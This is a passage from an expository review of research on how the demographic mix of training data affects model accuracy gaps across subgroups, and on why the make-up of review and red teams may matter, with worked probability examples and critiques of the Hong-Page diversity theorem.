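The scaling law doesn't explain why a subgroup's own examples matter a great deal in some cases and hardly at all in others. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, look for an explanation in the model's latent representation, the list of numbers it computes from each input. A neural network might turn a chest X-ray into 1,024 numbers, from which its final layer predicts the diagnosis. If men's and women's X-rays with the same diagnosis produce similar numbers, the final layer can learn to diagnose women from men's X-rays.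 Otherwise, it needs examples from both.

Their latent separation hypothesis is that the further apart two subgroups are in a pre-trained model's representations, the more the model's accuracy on each subgroup depends on that subgroup's share of the fine-tuning data. They compare only inputs with the same correct answer and measure the distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Total variation is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

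They prove that if this distance is at most ε, changing the mix changes a subgroup's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by half a percentage point, the limit is 4.5 points. The proof assumes that the representations stay fixed while the developer retrains the final layer. A large distance allows a large effect but does not guarantee one.

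The first test used red and green handwritten digits, which a model had to sort into odd and even. This task requires recognising the digit but not its colour. In the model's representations, digits below five were about twice as far from digits of five and above as red digits were from green ones. As the hypothesis predicts, accuracy on either range of digits dropped sharply when that range's share of the fine-tuning data fell, while the share of each colour made almost no difference.

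Alloula and colleagues then used chest X-rays, skin photographs and online comments. They divided each collection in several ways and varied a subgroup's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. For the comments, the task was to detect toxicity. When they fine-tuned the whole model, increasing a subgroup's share from 0% to 100% raised its accuracy by about 9 points if they had divided the comments by mention of sexual orientation, about 2 points if by mention of gender, and about 1 point if at random. In the X-rays, the angle of the image mattered more than the patient's sex or race.

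Separation correlated with sensitivity in all three collections, including when the team trained models from scratch. None of three rival explanations (scarcity in the original training data, low initial accuracy, and a lopsided ratio of positive to negative examples) predicted sensitivity consistently across the collections. But in the comments, low initial accuracy and a lopsided ratio were very strongly correlated with sensitivity, so it isn't possible to tell from that collection which explanation is right. Each correlation is also based on only a handful of ways of dividing the data.

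The team tried to test whether the separation between subgroups affects how much their shares of the data matter by training an X-ray model to keep the subgroups closer together. Average separation fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the effect of changing a subgroup's share fell from 1 point to zero. This is weak evidence of causation because overall accuracy also dropped, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the model may have become less responsive to its data in general. A separation of 0.87 is also still too large for the proof to set any useful limit.

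If the hypothesis holds, a developer could measure the separation between subgroups first and spend the data collection budget where separation is high. Alloula and colleagues warn that companies might misuse such a measurement to avoid collecting data on marginalised groups. A small distance between "white" and "non-white" patients, for instance, may hide a large distance between two groups within the "non-white" category.

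### What training experiments should find

These theories make several predictions that researchers can test by changing the training data and holding the rest constant:

1. Raising a subgroup's share from 0% to 10% should usually help it more than raising it from 40% to 50%.
2. Average accuracy should stay nearly flat across a wide range of mixes, even where the accuracy of individual subgroups changes considerably.
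3. Where floors differ, a gap should survive balancing and further data of the same kind, but shrink when researchers add an informative feature or correct the labels.
4. Subgroups that are far apart in a model's representations before fine-tuning should gain more from a larger share than subgroups that overlap.
5. Adding examples with prejudiced labels should help a subgroup less than adding correctly labelled ones, and may harm it.

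If balancing the data has no effect in an experiment, that result alone doesn't show whether the model predicts well for the subgroup. The model may already have learned what it needs from other people's data, leaving the subgroup's error close to a floor that may be low. But if the floor is high, predictions for the subgroup will stay bad until somebody improves the measurements or the labels.

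## Training experiments that vary whose data the model learns from

In training experiments, balancing the data often narrows a performance gap but rarely closes it, and sometimes makes almost no difference. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of how developers choose training data for language models, makes a stronger claim: "Balanced data is a prerequisite for equitable and generalizable LLMs."

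The clearest experiments keep the total amount of data fixed. If a developer adds 10,000 recordings of Yorkshire speakers and errors for Yorkshire callers fall, the cause may be the speakers' accents or the larger amount of data. Replacing 10,000 recordings of other people with the Yorkshire recordings would test the effect of the mix alone.

### Same amount of data, different people

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Talking-Bench*, ran such a test on software that detects deepfakes, here AI-generated videos of people talking. They trained each of four detectors twice, each time on 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos. One training set was balanced by sex, age and race. In the other, 65% of the people were male, and white people outnumbered Black people by more than three to one. Both sets had the same number of individuals, and their fakes came from the same mix of programs. The researchers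 then gave all the detectors the same balanced test.

All four detectors were 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points more accurate overall with balanced training. The accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups shrank by about half or more. In a larger comparison, with 4,743 videos in each set, the gap shrank for only two of the four detectors.

| Detector | Gap, unbalanced (2,208 videos) | Gap, balanced (2,208 videos) | Gap, unbalanced (4,743 videos) | Gap, balanced (4,743 videos) |
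|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 3.9 points | 1.5 points | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| FTCN | 4.2 points | 2.2 points | 3.1 points | 3.4 points |
| TALL | 4.4 points | 1.2 points | 3.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Adapter | 2.5 points | 1.2 points | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |

The test included only 291 real videos, about 36 for each combination of sex and race, so one more misjudged video raises a subgroup's false-alarm rate by nearly 3 points. Wu and colleagues also trained Xception on an unbalanced set of 1,489 videos. Its accuracy gap was 1.2 points, half the gap after training on the balanced set of 4,743. The two sets differed in size as well as composition, but both differences should have favoured the balanced set.

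The researchers suspect that the detectors were partly recognising faces instead of detecting signs of forgery. In the main test, the real and fake videos show different people. When the team instead made fakes of the people in the real videos, the detectors did about as well as guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the mix of people affects a model's gaps than that a balanced detector would protect people equally.

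Researchers have tested a wider range of mixes in face recognition, where a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes an experiment in which Albiero and colleagues trained the same kind of model on five sets of photographs, varying the share of women from none to all. Each set had about 22,500 people and 1.89 million images. The table shows how often each model correctly matched two pictures of the same person, for white people in a collection of mugshot-style photographs. The threshold for a match was strict enough that the models rarely matched pictures of different people.

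| Women in the training data | Men matched | Women matched | Men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% | 4.56 points |
| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 2.70 points |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 1.79 points |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 1.02 points |
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% | −6.80 points |

These results fit two predictions of the statistical theory. Raising women's share from 0% to 25% added 1.57 points to their match rate, but raising their share from 50% to 75% added only 0.12. The average match rate for the two sexes also stayed between 97.9% and 98.4% across the three mixed sets.

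When trained on equal numbers of men and women, the model still failed to match women more than three times as often as it failed to match men. The gap between the sexes was smallest when women made up 75% of the training data, mainly because men's results got worse. The pattern was similar for Black people in the same collection, where the gap was 1.28 points with equal shares and 0.58 with 75% women. In a third test collection, every match rate was above 99.5%, so changing the training mix could make little difference.

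### Gaps that remain after balancing

Similar gaps appear in tasks other than identifying people. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, trained a model to guess people's ages from photographs in FairFace, a dataset designed to be roughly balanced by race and sex. They first removed photographs so that every racial group had the same number of photographs and the same spread of ages. The model still did worst on people whom annotators labelled as Black.

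Bell and Sagun also trained a separate model on each group to see whether the photographs of Black people were simply harder. They compared the performance gaps between these models with the gaps within a single model trained on all groups. In all but one comparison, Black people were further behind in the shared model than in the separate ones. White people's advantage or disadvantage relative to other groups was smaller in the shared model.

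The researchers attribute this to the way a network tends to learn whatever it finds easy first, at the expense of what it finds hard. They measure how shared training changes the gap with an amplification factor, k = d/d̃, where d is the gap in the shared model and d̃ is the gap between the separate models. If separate training gives a 10-point gap and shared training gives a 12-point gap, k is 1.2. In tests on photographs of animals and objects, k averaged 1.19 for ResNet-18, a widely used network, and 0.84 for LeNet, a much simpler one. LeNet is still not a good remedy, because the simpler networks had poor accuracy overall and may just have served every group badly.

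A second experiment used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Bell and Sagun used the same number of images from each quarter of the income range and trained a model to name the objects. It was least accurate for the poorest homes, and the shared model again widened that gap. This comparison is less controlled than the one with faces because there were too few images to match the objects across incomes, so some of the gap may reflect which objects were photographed.

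For the age task, the researchers then went beyond equal numbers by putting back all the photographs of Black people that they had removed when trimming the collection. This group then had about 1.6 times as many photographs as each of the others, and its gap with every other group narrowed. Showing the model the same photographs of Black people twice as often also helped, but less. The researchers did not try either remedy on Dollar Street.

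Adding photographs made the training set larger as well as changing its mix. Albiero's experiment kept the total the same, so it is better evidence for giving a badly served group more than an equal share. In both cases, the researchers could identify the group that needed more data only after training and testing a model, so a developer who fixes every group's share before training can't make that adjustment.

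### What balancing costs

The easiest way to balance a dataset is to discard examples from the larger groups. Albiero and colleagues did this with a training set of 59,563 men and 22,499 women, removing men until the numbers were equal. Among white people in the mugshot-style collection, the share of correct matches fell from 99.39% to 99.09% for women and from 99.81% to 99.65% for men, so the gap between the sexes grew slightly. Training on the men's photographs had apparently helped the model match women.

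That result came from training with a modern objective, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. With an older objective, the same change improved the match rate for women from 83.07% to 88.42% and for men from 91.55% to 95.04%. The photographs were identical in the two experiments, so the effect of discarding data depended on the training objective. The modern objective produced far more accurate models with either dataset, so its result is more relevant to developers today.

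The loss was larger in Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*. They trained models to identify Twitter users who had reported a depression diagnosis, from a pool of 1,400 such users and 1,400 others. The models did badly for men of colour, so the team compared three kinds of training set. One used all the data, another matched the estimated demographic make-up of American Twitter users with depression, and the third had equal numbers from each group. The scores below combine the share of depressed users a model found with the share of its flags that were correct, and 1 is perfect.

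| Group | All data | Representative | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Aguirre and colleagues conclude that training on equal numbers from each group made the model considerably fairer but reduced its performance. On one of their measures, the average difference between groups fell from 0.18 to 0.12. Most of that narrowing came from worse results for groups other than men of colour, who gained only 0.03, which is within the margin of error. White men and white women each lost 0.15. The representative set raised the score for men of colour by 0.11 and harmed the other groups less.

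Training set size may explain some of this, because the smallest group usually limits how large a set with equal numbers can be. The groups are also uncertain, because software inferred each user's race from the language of their tweets, with about 82% accuracy in earlier tests. There were so few people of colour that the team had to combine several ethnic groups.

Balancing can also move errors from one subgroup to another. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) compiled BalancedFace, a dataset that aims for even shares across 189 combinations of age, race and sex. They trained the same kind of model on it and on two older collections, UTKFace and FairFace, to label faces as male or female. The model correctly labelled 55.0% of Black women when trained on UTKFace, 65.0% with FairFace and 72.1% with BalancedFace. Among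 women, accuracy for the best-served and worst-served racial groups differed by 19.5 percentage points with FairFace and 8.9 with BalancedFace.

But accuracy for Black men fell from 92.5% with UTKFace to 75.8% with FairFace and 73.5% with BalancedFace. Averaged equally over the two sexes, accuracy for Black people was 73.8% with UTKFace and 72.8% with BalancedFace. The UTKFace model had labeled Black faces as male too often, and balancing mostly evened out the errors between the sexes. This helped the women whom the UTKFace model had misclassified, but it didn't make the model better at classifying Black faces in general.

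Bahiru and colleagues report a small loss of overall accuracy. Their comparison is weaker than those using datasets of matched size, because their three datasets differ in size and each apparently supplied its own test photographs. Some of the improvement could come from easier photographs in the BalancedFace test.

The makeup of the test group also affects whether balancing the training data appears to reduce accuracy. The deepfake detectors became more accurate overall, but this was measured on a balanced test, where small subgroups count as much as large ones. A developer who measures no loss of accuracy on a balanced test may still find one among the product's actual users.

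### What a headcount leaves out

All these datasets were balanced by counting people or examples. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, argue that equal counts can hide more important differences. In three face datasets whose makers had presented them as balanced, they found that brightness, head angle and image quality varied widely, with some photographs almost black and others badly overexposed. If one group has more dim or sideways pictures than another, a recogniser can look biased even if it handles comparable pictures of both groups equally well.

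Wu and Bowyer's criticism is mainly about test sets. They tested with 200, 100 and 50 people per group, and the distributions of the model's similarity scores barely changed. They conclude that equal group sizes are irrelevant to a fair comparison in one-to-one matching. A small group still gives a less precise estimate, but making the groups equal in size doesn't make their photographs equally difficult.

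They then built a test set with stricter limits on brightness, head angle and image quality. In one of the older collections, at a threshold set using white men, the model mistook two different Asian women for the same person about 53 times as often as it did two different white men. In the new set, drawn from the same source of photographs, the ratio was 16. Poorly matched image conditions had therefore exaggerated the disparity, but a large one remained.

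Wu and Bowyer note that varied head angles in a training set help a face recogniser, so a developer shouldn't discard every sideways photograph. But if one group appears from many angles and another almost always faces the camera, the model could be poor at recognising people in the second group when they turn their heads. A training set can have this imbalance even when it includes equal numbers of people from each group.

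In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) criticise the ethnic categories used to balance training data. They started with a training set of about 28,000 people, with equal numbers labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. A face recognition model trained on it was 96.67% accurate for people labelled Caucasian and 93.38% accurate for those labelled African. The researchers argue that people with the same label don't contribute equally to a model's ability to recognise that group, so each person should have a score on a continuous scale.

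The scores came from a classifier trained to estimate the probability that a photograph belonged to each of the four categories. One experiment removed half the people labelled African from the training data and kept everyone else. Accuracy for that group was 92.78% when the half with the highest African scores remained, 91.92% with a random half, and 89.95% with the lowest-scoring half. The choice of which half to keep mattered less for people labelled Indian and hardly at all for the other two groups.

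Neto and colleagues then used the scores to rebalance the whole set in three ways. The simplest method gives each person the average score of their photographs, and each group the average score of its people. It repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring person from the group with the lowest average, which raises that average towards the others. The second method gives more weight to people with many photographs. The third compares group totals and removes people from the group with the highest total. The table compares each method with random removal, which keeps the number of people in each group roughly equal.

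| People kept | Gap, random removal | Gap, average scores | Gap, weighted by photographs | Gap, group totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,500 | 3.13 points | 2.69 points | 2.20 points | 2.90 points |
| 21,000 | 3.35 points | 2.68 points | 2.59 points | 3.84 points |
| 14,000 | 3.82 points | 1.25 points | 3.81 points | 3.75 points |

Balancing on average scores narrowed the accuracy gap between groups at all three training-set sizes, and most when half the people were removed. At that size, average accuracy was 91.75%, the same as with random removal, but accuracy was about a percentage point higher for people labelled African and nearly two points lower for those labelled Caucasian. The other methods had mixed effects on the gap. Their average accuracy was higher than with random removal, but they tend to keep people with many photographs, so their training sets probably contained more images.

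One possible explanation is that low scores simply identify mislabelled people. Neto and colleagues tested this by relabelling everyone according to the classifier and repeating the experiment, and balancing on average scores still narrowed the gap. A more troubling objection is that the method keeps faces that fit a category well and discards the rest, since a high African score, for example, means that a classifier finds a face easy to put in the African category. The test used the same four categories, so it can't show what happens to people of mixed ancestry, who may be the ones the method removes.

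### Language models

Varying whose data a language model learns from is difficult, partly because the phrase can refer to the people who wrote the text, the people it mentions or the people who compiled it. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compared the text used to train two kinds of small language model and found that both collections mentioned men more than women. The resulting models also leaned towards men. This fits with the idea that models copy the imbalance, but neither collection mentioned men and women equally, so the comparison can't show what effect equal mentions would have had.

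In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two language models, one trained on many languages and the other mainly on Bengali, to judge whether a passage was positive or negative. They used different datasets of Bengali text and found no significant relationship between the direction of each model's bias on gender, religion and nationality and the backgrounds of the people who had developed its dataset.

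That is some evidence against assuming that a dataset's makers pass their own leanings on to a model, but it isn't strong evidence that their backgrounds make no difference. Each dataset counts as one observation, however many passages it contains, and the researchers had to leave out datasets whose developers' details they could not obtain. Any differences in subject matter or labelling could also hide an effect of who made the datasets.

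### Why the results differ

Balancing tends to help most when a model has learned to use group membership as a clue to the answer. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, 2021) trained models to decide whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. In the training data, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men were blond. A model could therefore score well by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair, but it would then make mistakes on blond men.

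The researchers cut every combination of sex and hair colour down to 1,387 photographs, the number of blond men. This left about 5,500 of the original 163,000. Accuracy on the lowest-scoring combination still rose from 79.7% to 85.6%. The discarded photographs had reinforced a misleading clue, so removing them did less harm than expected. In face recognition, the opposite happened under the modern training objective, probably because the model had learned skills from men's photographs that it also used on women.

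Idrissi and colleagues found the same benefit when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to detect toxic online comments. In the training data, 16.4% of comments that mentioned a group such as women or Muslims were toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. Balancing the combinations of mention and toxicity raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 61.3% to 71.8%. When the researchers balanced only the numbers of toxic and harmless comments, that accuracy fell to 51.2%. A dataset can therefore be balanced in one respect and still contain the link that misleads the model.

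Balancing weakens such a link, but the model can still detect the trait. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a study of tissue slides, found that models could predict patients' sex almost as well after balanced training as before. In Bell and Sagun's experiment with ages, every racial group already had the same spread of ages, so there was no comparable link to remove and less for equal numbers to correct.

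Some gaps come from the pictures people give a system when they use it, and more varied training data may do little about those gaps. In the mugshot-style photographs, the face filled 45% to 70% of the image for most men but only 25% to 45% for most women, largely because women's hairstyles covered more of the face. Albiero and colleagues masked the images and selected men's photographs so that both sexes showed about the same amount of face. With no change to its training data, the model then failed to match two photographs of the same woman no more often than two of the same man, among both Black and white people. It still mistook two different women for the same person more often than it did two different men.

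Hairstyle is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Wu and Bowyer balanced the visible area of the face in less controlled photographs, the gap between men's and women's scores for two photographs of the same person shrank by about 24% on average, but it did not shrink for Indian people. For photographs of different people, the gap grew among Indian and white people and shrank among Black people. The cause of a gap can differ between ethnic groups and between kinds of error.

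In other cases, the clues that a model relies on don't work for one group. Earlier studies found that depressed Twitter users used words such as "I" and "me" more often. In the larger of their two datasets, Aguirre and colleagues found no such difference among men of colour, the group with the worst results. Adding more men of colour in the same proportions wouldn't make those words informative for them. The model would need other clues, and perhaps better labels, since the comparison group could include people with depression who had never mentioned it online.

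The task matters too. Recognising faces requires distinguishing between people who look alike, so a model benefits from training on images of many different women. Reading a chest X-ray may depend less on sex, which would fit the earlier finding that the angle of the image mattered more.

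## Arguments and formal models: why the make-up of a review team could matter

Unlike new training data, new reviewers can change a model only if developers act on their judgments. Most arguments that a more diverse team would help concern what reviewers know, how they search for faults, whether they make the same mistakes and how they treat one another's opinions. Another argument is that people affected by a system may be entitled to a say in it, even if the team finds nothing new.

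### What makes a team diverse

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021) point out in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* that machine learning researchers use "diversity" to mean several things. An egalitarian team has equal numbers from each group, like a balanced sample. A representative team matches the make-up of a chosen population. A normic team departs from whichever group usually dominates, so a marginalised group may make up a larger share of the team than of the population.

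Suppose a tenth of a chatbot's users belong to a group that others often abuse. A representative team of ten would include one member of that group, an egalitarian team would include five, and a normic team might include seven. A company could truthfully call any of these teams diverse. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that people who confuse the three concepts can draw unjustified conclusions from research, because each concept tends to come with its own reasons for valuing diversity.

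### Knowledge from experience

Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers such as Sandra Harding and Alison Wylie developed, starts from the idea that people's knowledge depends partly on their social position. Many standpoint theorists add that marginalised people can, in some settings, understand an institution better than the people who benefit from it, because those who benefit have less reason to notice its faults. For example, the patient who called four times without making Emma understand her learned of a fault in the system that callers with other accents had no occasion to discover.

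Fazelpour and De-Arteaga apply this idea to people who label hate speech. The targets of a slur may recognise it when most people treat it as ordinary language. For a collection of Spanish posts, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest giving each post to a rater who knows the local variety, for example a Mexican for Mexican posts and an Argentinian for Argentinian ones. Recognising slurs may be useful more widely than knowing a dialect, because the targeted group may also be better at judging what everyone else writes. Both cases support demographic matching, which means assigning outputs about a subgroup to reviewers who belong to it, but only the slur case gives a reason to prefer a normic team.

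Personal experience may be most useful before there are any outputs to review. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite a healthcare algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how much care they needed. It underestimated Black patients' needs because they had less access to care, so less was spent on treating them. Somebody who had watched relatives go without treatment might have questioned that measure at the start. A reviewer who later checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs accurately could have found nothing wrong.

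Belonging to a group doesn't guarantee insight, though. A Dalit engineer who grew up in London may know less about caste insults in Bihar than a higher-caste social worker who has spent ten years there. Standpoint theorists accept this. In Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's account, membership makes a person more likely to reach a marginalised group's standpoint, but getting there takes active engagement with the issues. Whether that standpoint helps with a given question is an empirical matter. This weakens the case for recruiting by questionnaire, since a developer who wants knowledge of caste insults in Bihar might do better to hire the social worker.

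A developer could also put insiders' knowledge into written instructions for all reviewers. This works for harms that somebody has already described, such as known slurs, but not for harms that nobody on the team has noticed.

This argument applies to AI review only if experience makes the harm easier to see in the outputs that reviewers receive, and the reviewers have had that experience. An insulting answer about caste could meet these conditions, but a 3-point performance gap probably wouldn't, because nobody can see it by reading outputs one at a time. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga also note that labelling abuse may do more psychological damage to the people the abuse targets.

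### How often a team notices a harm

In this invented example, an in-group reviewer, who belongs to the subgroup that an output is about, notices a harm with probability 0.30. An out-group reviewer, who doesn't belong to it, notices the harm with probability 0.05. Each reviewer works alone and notices the harm independently of the others.

A team misses the harm only if every member misses it. Five out-group reviewers all miss it with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, so they catch it 23% of the time. Replacing two of them with in-group reviewers reduces the probability of a miss to 0.95³ × 0.70², or 42%, so the mixed team catches it 58% of the time. A developer would need 17 out-group reviewers to do as well.

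The first in-group reviewer raises the chance of catching a harm by 20 percentage points and the second by 15, which is a reason to spread places among groups. If five groups each faced a different harm of this kind, a team with one member from each group would have a 43% chance of catching each harm. Five reviewers from a single group would have an 83% chance of catching that group's harm but only a 23% chance of catching each of the others, an average of 35%. The case for spreading places is weaker if one group's harms are much more common or serious.

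These figures assume that the developer acts on any single objection. The table shows what happens if the developer requires more.

| Team | At least one must flag it | At least two must flag it | At least three must flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five out-group reviewers | 23% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Three out-group, two in-group | 58% | 15% | 1.6% |
| Five in-group reviewers | 83% | 47% | 16% |

Under a majority rule, the mixed team catches the harm about 1.6% of the time. That is far more often than a team of five out-group reviewers would under the same rule, but less often than one out-group reviewer working alone, who would catch it 5% of the time. Even when both in-group members object, the team misses the harm unless at least one out-group colleague agrees.

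Majority voting does reduce false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, a developer who acts on any single flag will reject nearly 10% of them, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 under a majority rule. Across a million outputs, acting on single flags could produce almost 100,000 false alarms. False alarms matter much less when a red team submits 200 reports, because somebody can check each one. Adding a few in-group members is therefore more likely to affect a red team's findings than to change labels decided by majority vote. A developer can also send outputs with one or two flags to a second, better-informed panel. Fine-tuning experiments, discussed later, have measured how much the choice of rule affects a model.

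### Judges who make different mistakes

The detection example also assumed that reviewers' misses are independent. If five out-group reviewers always overlook the same things, perhaps because they all follow the same guidelines, the team will catch the harm 5% of the time instead of 23%.

The same problem arises when people score outputs. Suppose two equally accurate judges rate how offensive an answer is. Each score differs from the right one by a random error with variance s², the average squared size of the error. The correlation between the two judges' errors is r, which is 1 if the errors always match and 0 if they are unrelated. The error in the average of the two scores has variance

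(s² + s² + 2rs²)/4 = s²(1 + r)/2

If the correlation r between two judges is 1, the second judge adds nothing. If r is 0.8, averaging reduces the variance by 10%, and if r is 0.2, by 40%. With n judges, each with variance s², the variance of the average is s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, which cannot fall below rs². A thousand judges with a correlation of 0.8 would therefore have a higher variance (at least 0.8s²) than two judges with a correlation of 0.2 (0.6s²).

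Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. If both tend to rate jokes about Dalits two points too mild, so will their average. The expected squared error is then b² + s²(1 + r)/2, where b is the shared bias. With b = 2 and s² = 4, reducing r from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the expected squared error from 7.6 to 6.4. An unlimited number of judges who share the bias but have unrelated random errors would still leave it at 4. Replacing one of the two judges with someone without the bias would lower it to 3.4 at the lower correlation, which is a bigger improvement than adding any number of judges who share the bias.

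A judge who makes different mistakes may also make more of them. If two judges are unbiased and their errors are unrelated, adding the second improves on the first alone as long as the second's error variance is less than three times the first's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the limit falls to about 1.2 times.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that a team is good. Under the diversity prediction theorem, the squared error of a group's average equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their judgments. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, stresses that ability and diversity play unequal roles in this result. If the right score is 8, two judges who give 6 and 10 average 8 because their errors are in opposite directions and cancel out. Two judges who give 6 and 2 disagree by just as much, but both score too low,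 so their average is 4.

This argument applies to AI review only if there is a right score, errors are less correlated between groups than within them, and the developer combines the scores in a way that uses this lower correlation. A transcript is more likely to have a right score than a joke is. If a joke hurts some readers and not others, an average rating may describe nobody's reaction. An experiment on programmers, discussed later, tested whether people from different groups make less correlated errors.

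### Searching for faults together

Red teamers search for inputs that make a model fail, often building on what colleagues have tried. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier studies found diversity more important than individual ability for estimating a quantity, but that ability tended to matter more for hard technical problems. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argue that diversity can matter more in problem-solving too.

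In their main simulation, 2,000 points form a ring. Each point represents a possible solution and has a random value from 0 to 100 for how good that solution is. The problem-solvers, called agents, are simple search procedures, each with an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12. An agent with steps of 1, 4 and 11 looks one place ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then looks four places ahead, then eleven, then one again, and stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value. In a team, each agent starts where the previous one stopped, and they take turns until none can improve the solution.

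Teams of ten randomly chosen agents reached an average value of 94.53, compared with 92.56 for teams of the ten agents that did best alone. The best agents had similar steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. When Hong and Page allowed steps of up to 20, the random teams' lead rose from 2.0 to 2.6 points, but with twenty agents per team and the original steps, it was only 0.9. All the agents were fairly capable, with individual scores in one run ranging from 84.3 to 87.3.

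Hong and Page also prove a theorem, which rests on these main assumptions:

- No agent ever makes a solution worse.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever one agent gets stuck short of the best solution, another can improve on its position.
- One agent has a higher average score than any other.

According to the theorem, with probability one, there is a team size and a larger pool of agents for which a randomly drawn team does better than the pool's best performers.

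The mathematician Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), gives a counterexample to the theorem in which two solutions have the same value. Ruling out such ties repairs the theorem, but she argues that it then has almost no content. Suppose there are six kinds of agent, and each roll of a die picks one agent. A team of 50 picked this way will almost certainly include all six kinds, which by assumption always find the best solution together. If 10,000 more agents are picked the same way, the best 50 of them will almost certainly all be of the single best kind. By assumption, that kind sometimes fails, and 50 identical copies do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares a team containing every kind of agent with a team of clones, a choice that an employer never faces with real applicants.

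Thompson also reran the simulation with the most diverse teams possible by Hong and Page's measure. These teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams, so she attributes the original result to randomness.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, disagree. In their version of the simulation, random teams of nine won on 97.6% of 1,000 random rings. They argue that Hong and Page's measure of diversity was poor because it compares steps position by position, so an agent with steps of 1, 2 and 3 counts as completely different from one with steps of 3, 1 and 2, although both have the same three steps. Teams that Grim and colleagues built to cover as many different step lengths as possible clearly beat random ones. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* also defends the diversity explanation. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*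 dismisses Thompson's mathematical criticisms as "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but describes her discussion of randomisation as valuable.

These replies answer the point about randomness, but the theorem is still not much use to somebody choosing a team. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) accept the proof but say it supports only a relatively weak claim, that suitable numbers exist, and that nobody can responsibly infer anything about a real team from it. In their repeat of the simulation, the random teams won by trying almost every step length. Nearly half the random teams of ten had all twelve lengths between them, and only 13% lacked more than two.

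Expertise also helps little on random rings, because an agent that does well on one ring has no particular advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points more alike, as they might be in a problem where small improvements lead towards a good answer. Skill then carried over from one ring to another, and once the rings were smooth enough, teams of the best agents narrowly outscored random teams, for example by 0.760 to 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one of the smoother kinds of ring, random teams moved ahead again when agents could take steps of up to 24. Variety was more useful when there were more methods to try and when success on one problem did little to predict success on the next.

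Some red teaming may fit this model. The highest scorers in a contest to break a chatbot might all ask it to play a fictional villain, and so keep finding the same fault. A weaker tester who writes in Punjabi might find a different one. For the model to apply, testers would have to build on one another's attempts and agree on which outputs are worse. Romaniega lists the second condition, that every agent uses the same scale of value, as an assumption of the theorem. People in disputes over bias often disagree about that scale. Four reviewers who see nothing wrong with a joke about Dalits have no reason to follow up when a fifth objects to it.

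Labelling is even further from the model. If the only possible answers are "harmful" and "harmless", the theorem's assumptions contradict one another. An agent that doesn't always find the right answer must stay at the wrong one when it starts there. If every agent is like this, none can improve on the wrong answer, but another assumption requires that at least one can.

The model's agents also have no sex, age or ethnicity. Hong and Page distinguish differences in method, which they call functional diversity, from differences in identity such as ethnicity, and warn that groups with varied identities often have more conflict and less trust. Anyone who cites their result to support demographic recruitment needs separate evidence that people from different demographic groups look for faults in different ways.

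### Trust and conformity

People who all search in the same way may still treat colleagues' opinions differently depending on who holds them. In *Diversity, Trust and Conformity* (2022), Fazelpour and Steel simulate two groups with equal abilities. The agents repeatedly try one of two options, which succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time, and see the results of the colleagues they communicate with. Each agent always chooses the option that currently looks better, so a run of misleading results can make a whole team abandon the better one.

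In some simulations, the agents gave less weight to results from the other group. Neither group was more reliable, so this distrust was unjustified, but moderate amounts of it made teams more likely to agree on the right option. Misleading results persuaded fewer agents, which gave the team more time to gather evidence. A team of ten whose members gave the other group's results a tenth of the usual weight overtook a fully trusting team in fewer than 200 rounds. Teams with extreme distrust did worst. The benefit of moderate distrust was greatest when the groups were equal in size, and it appeared only when every agent communicated with every other.

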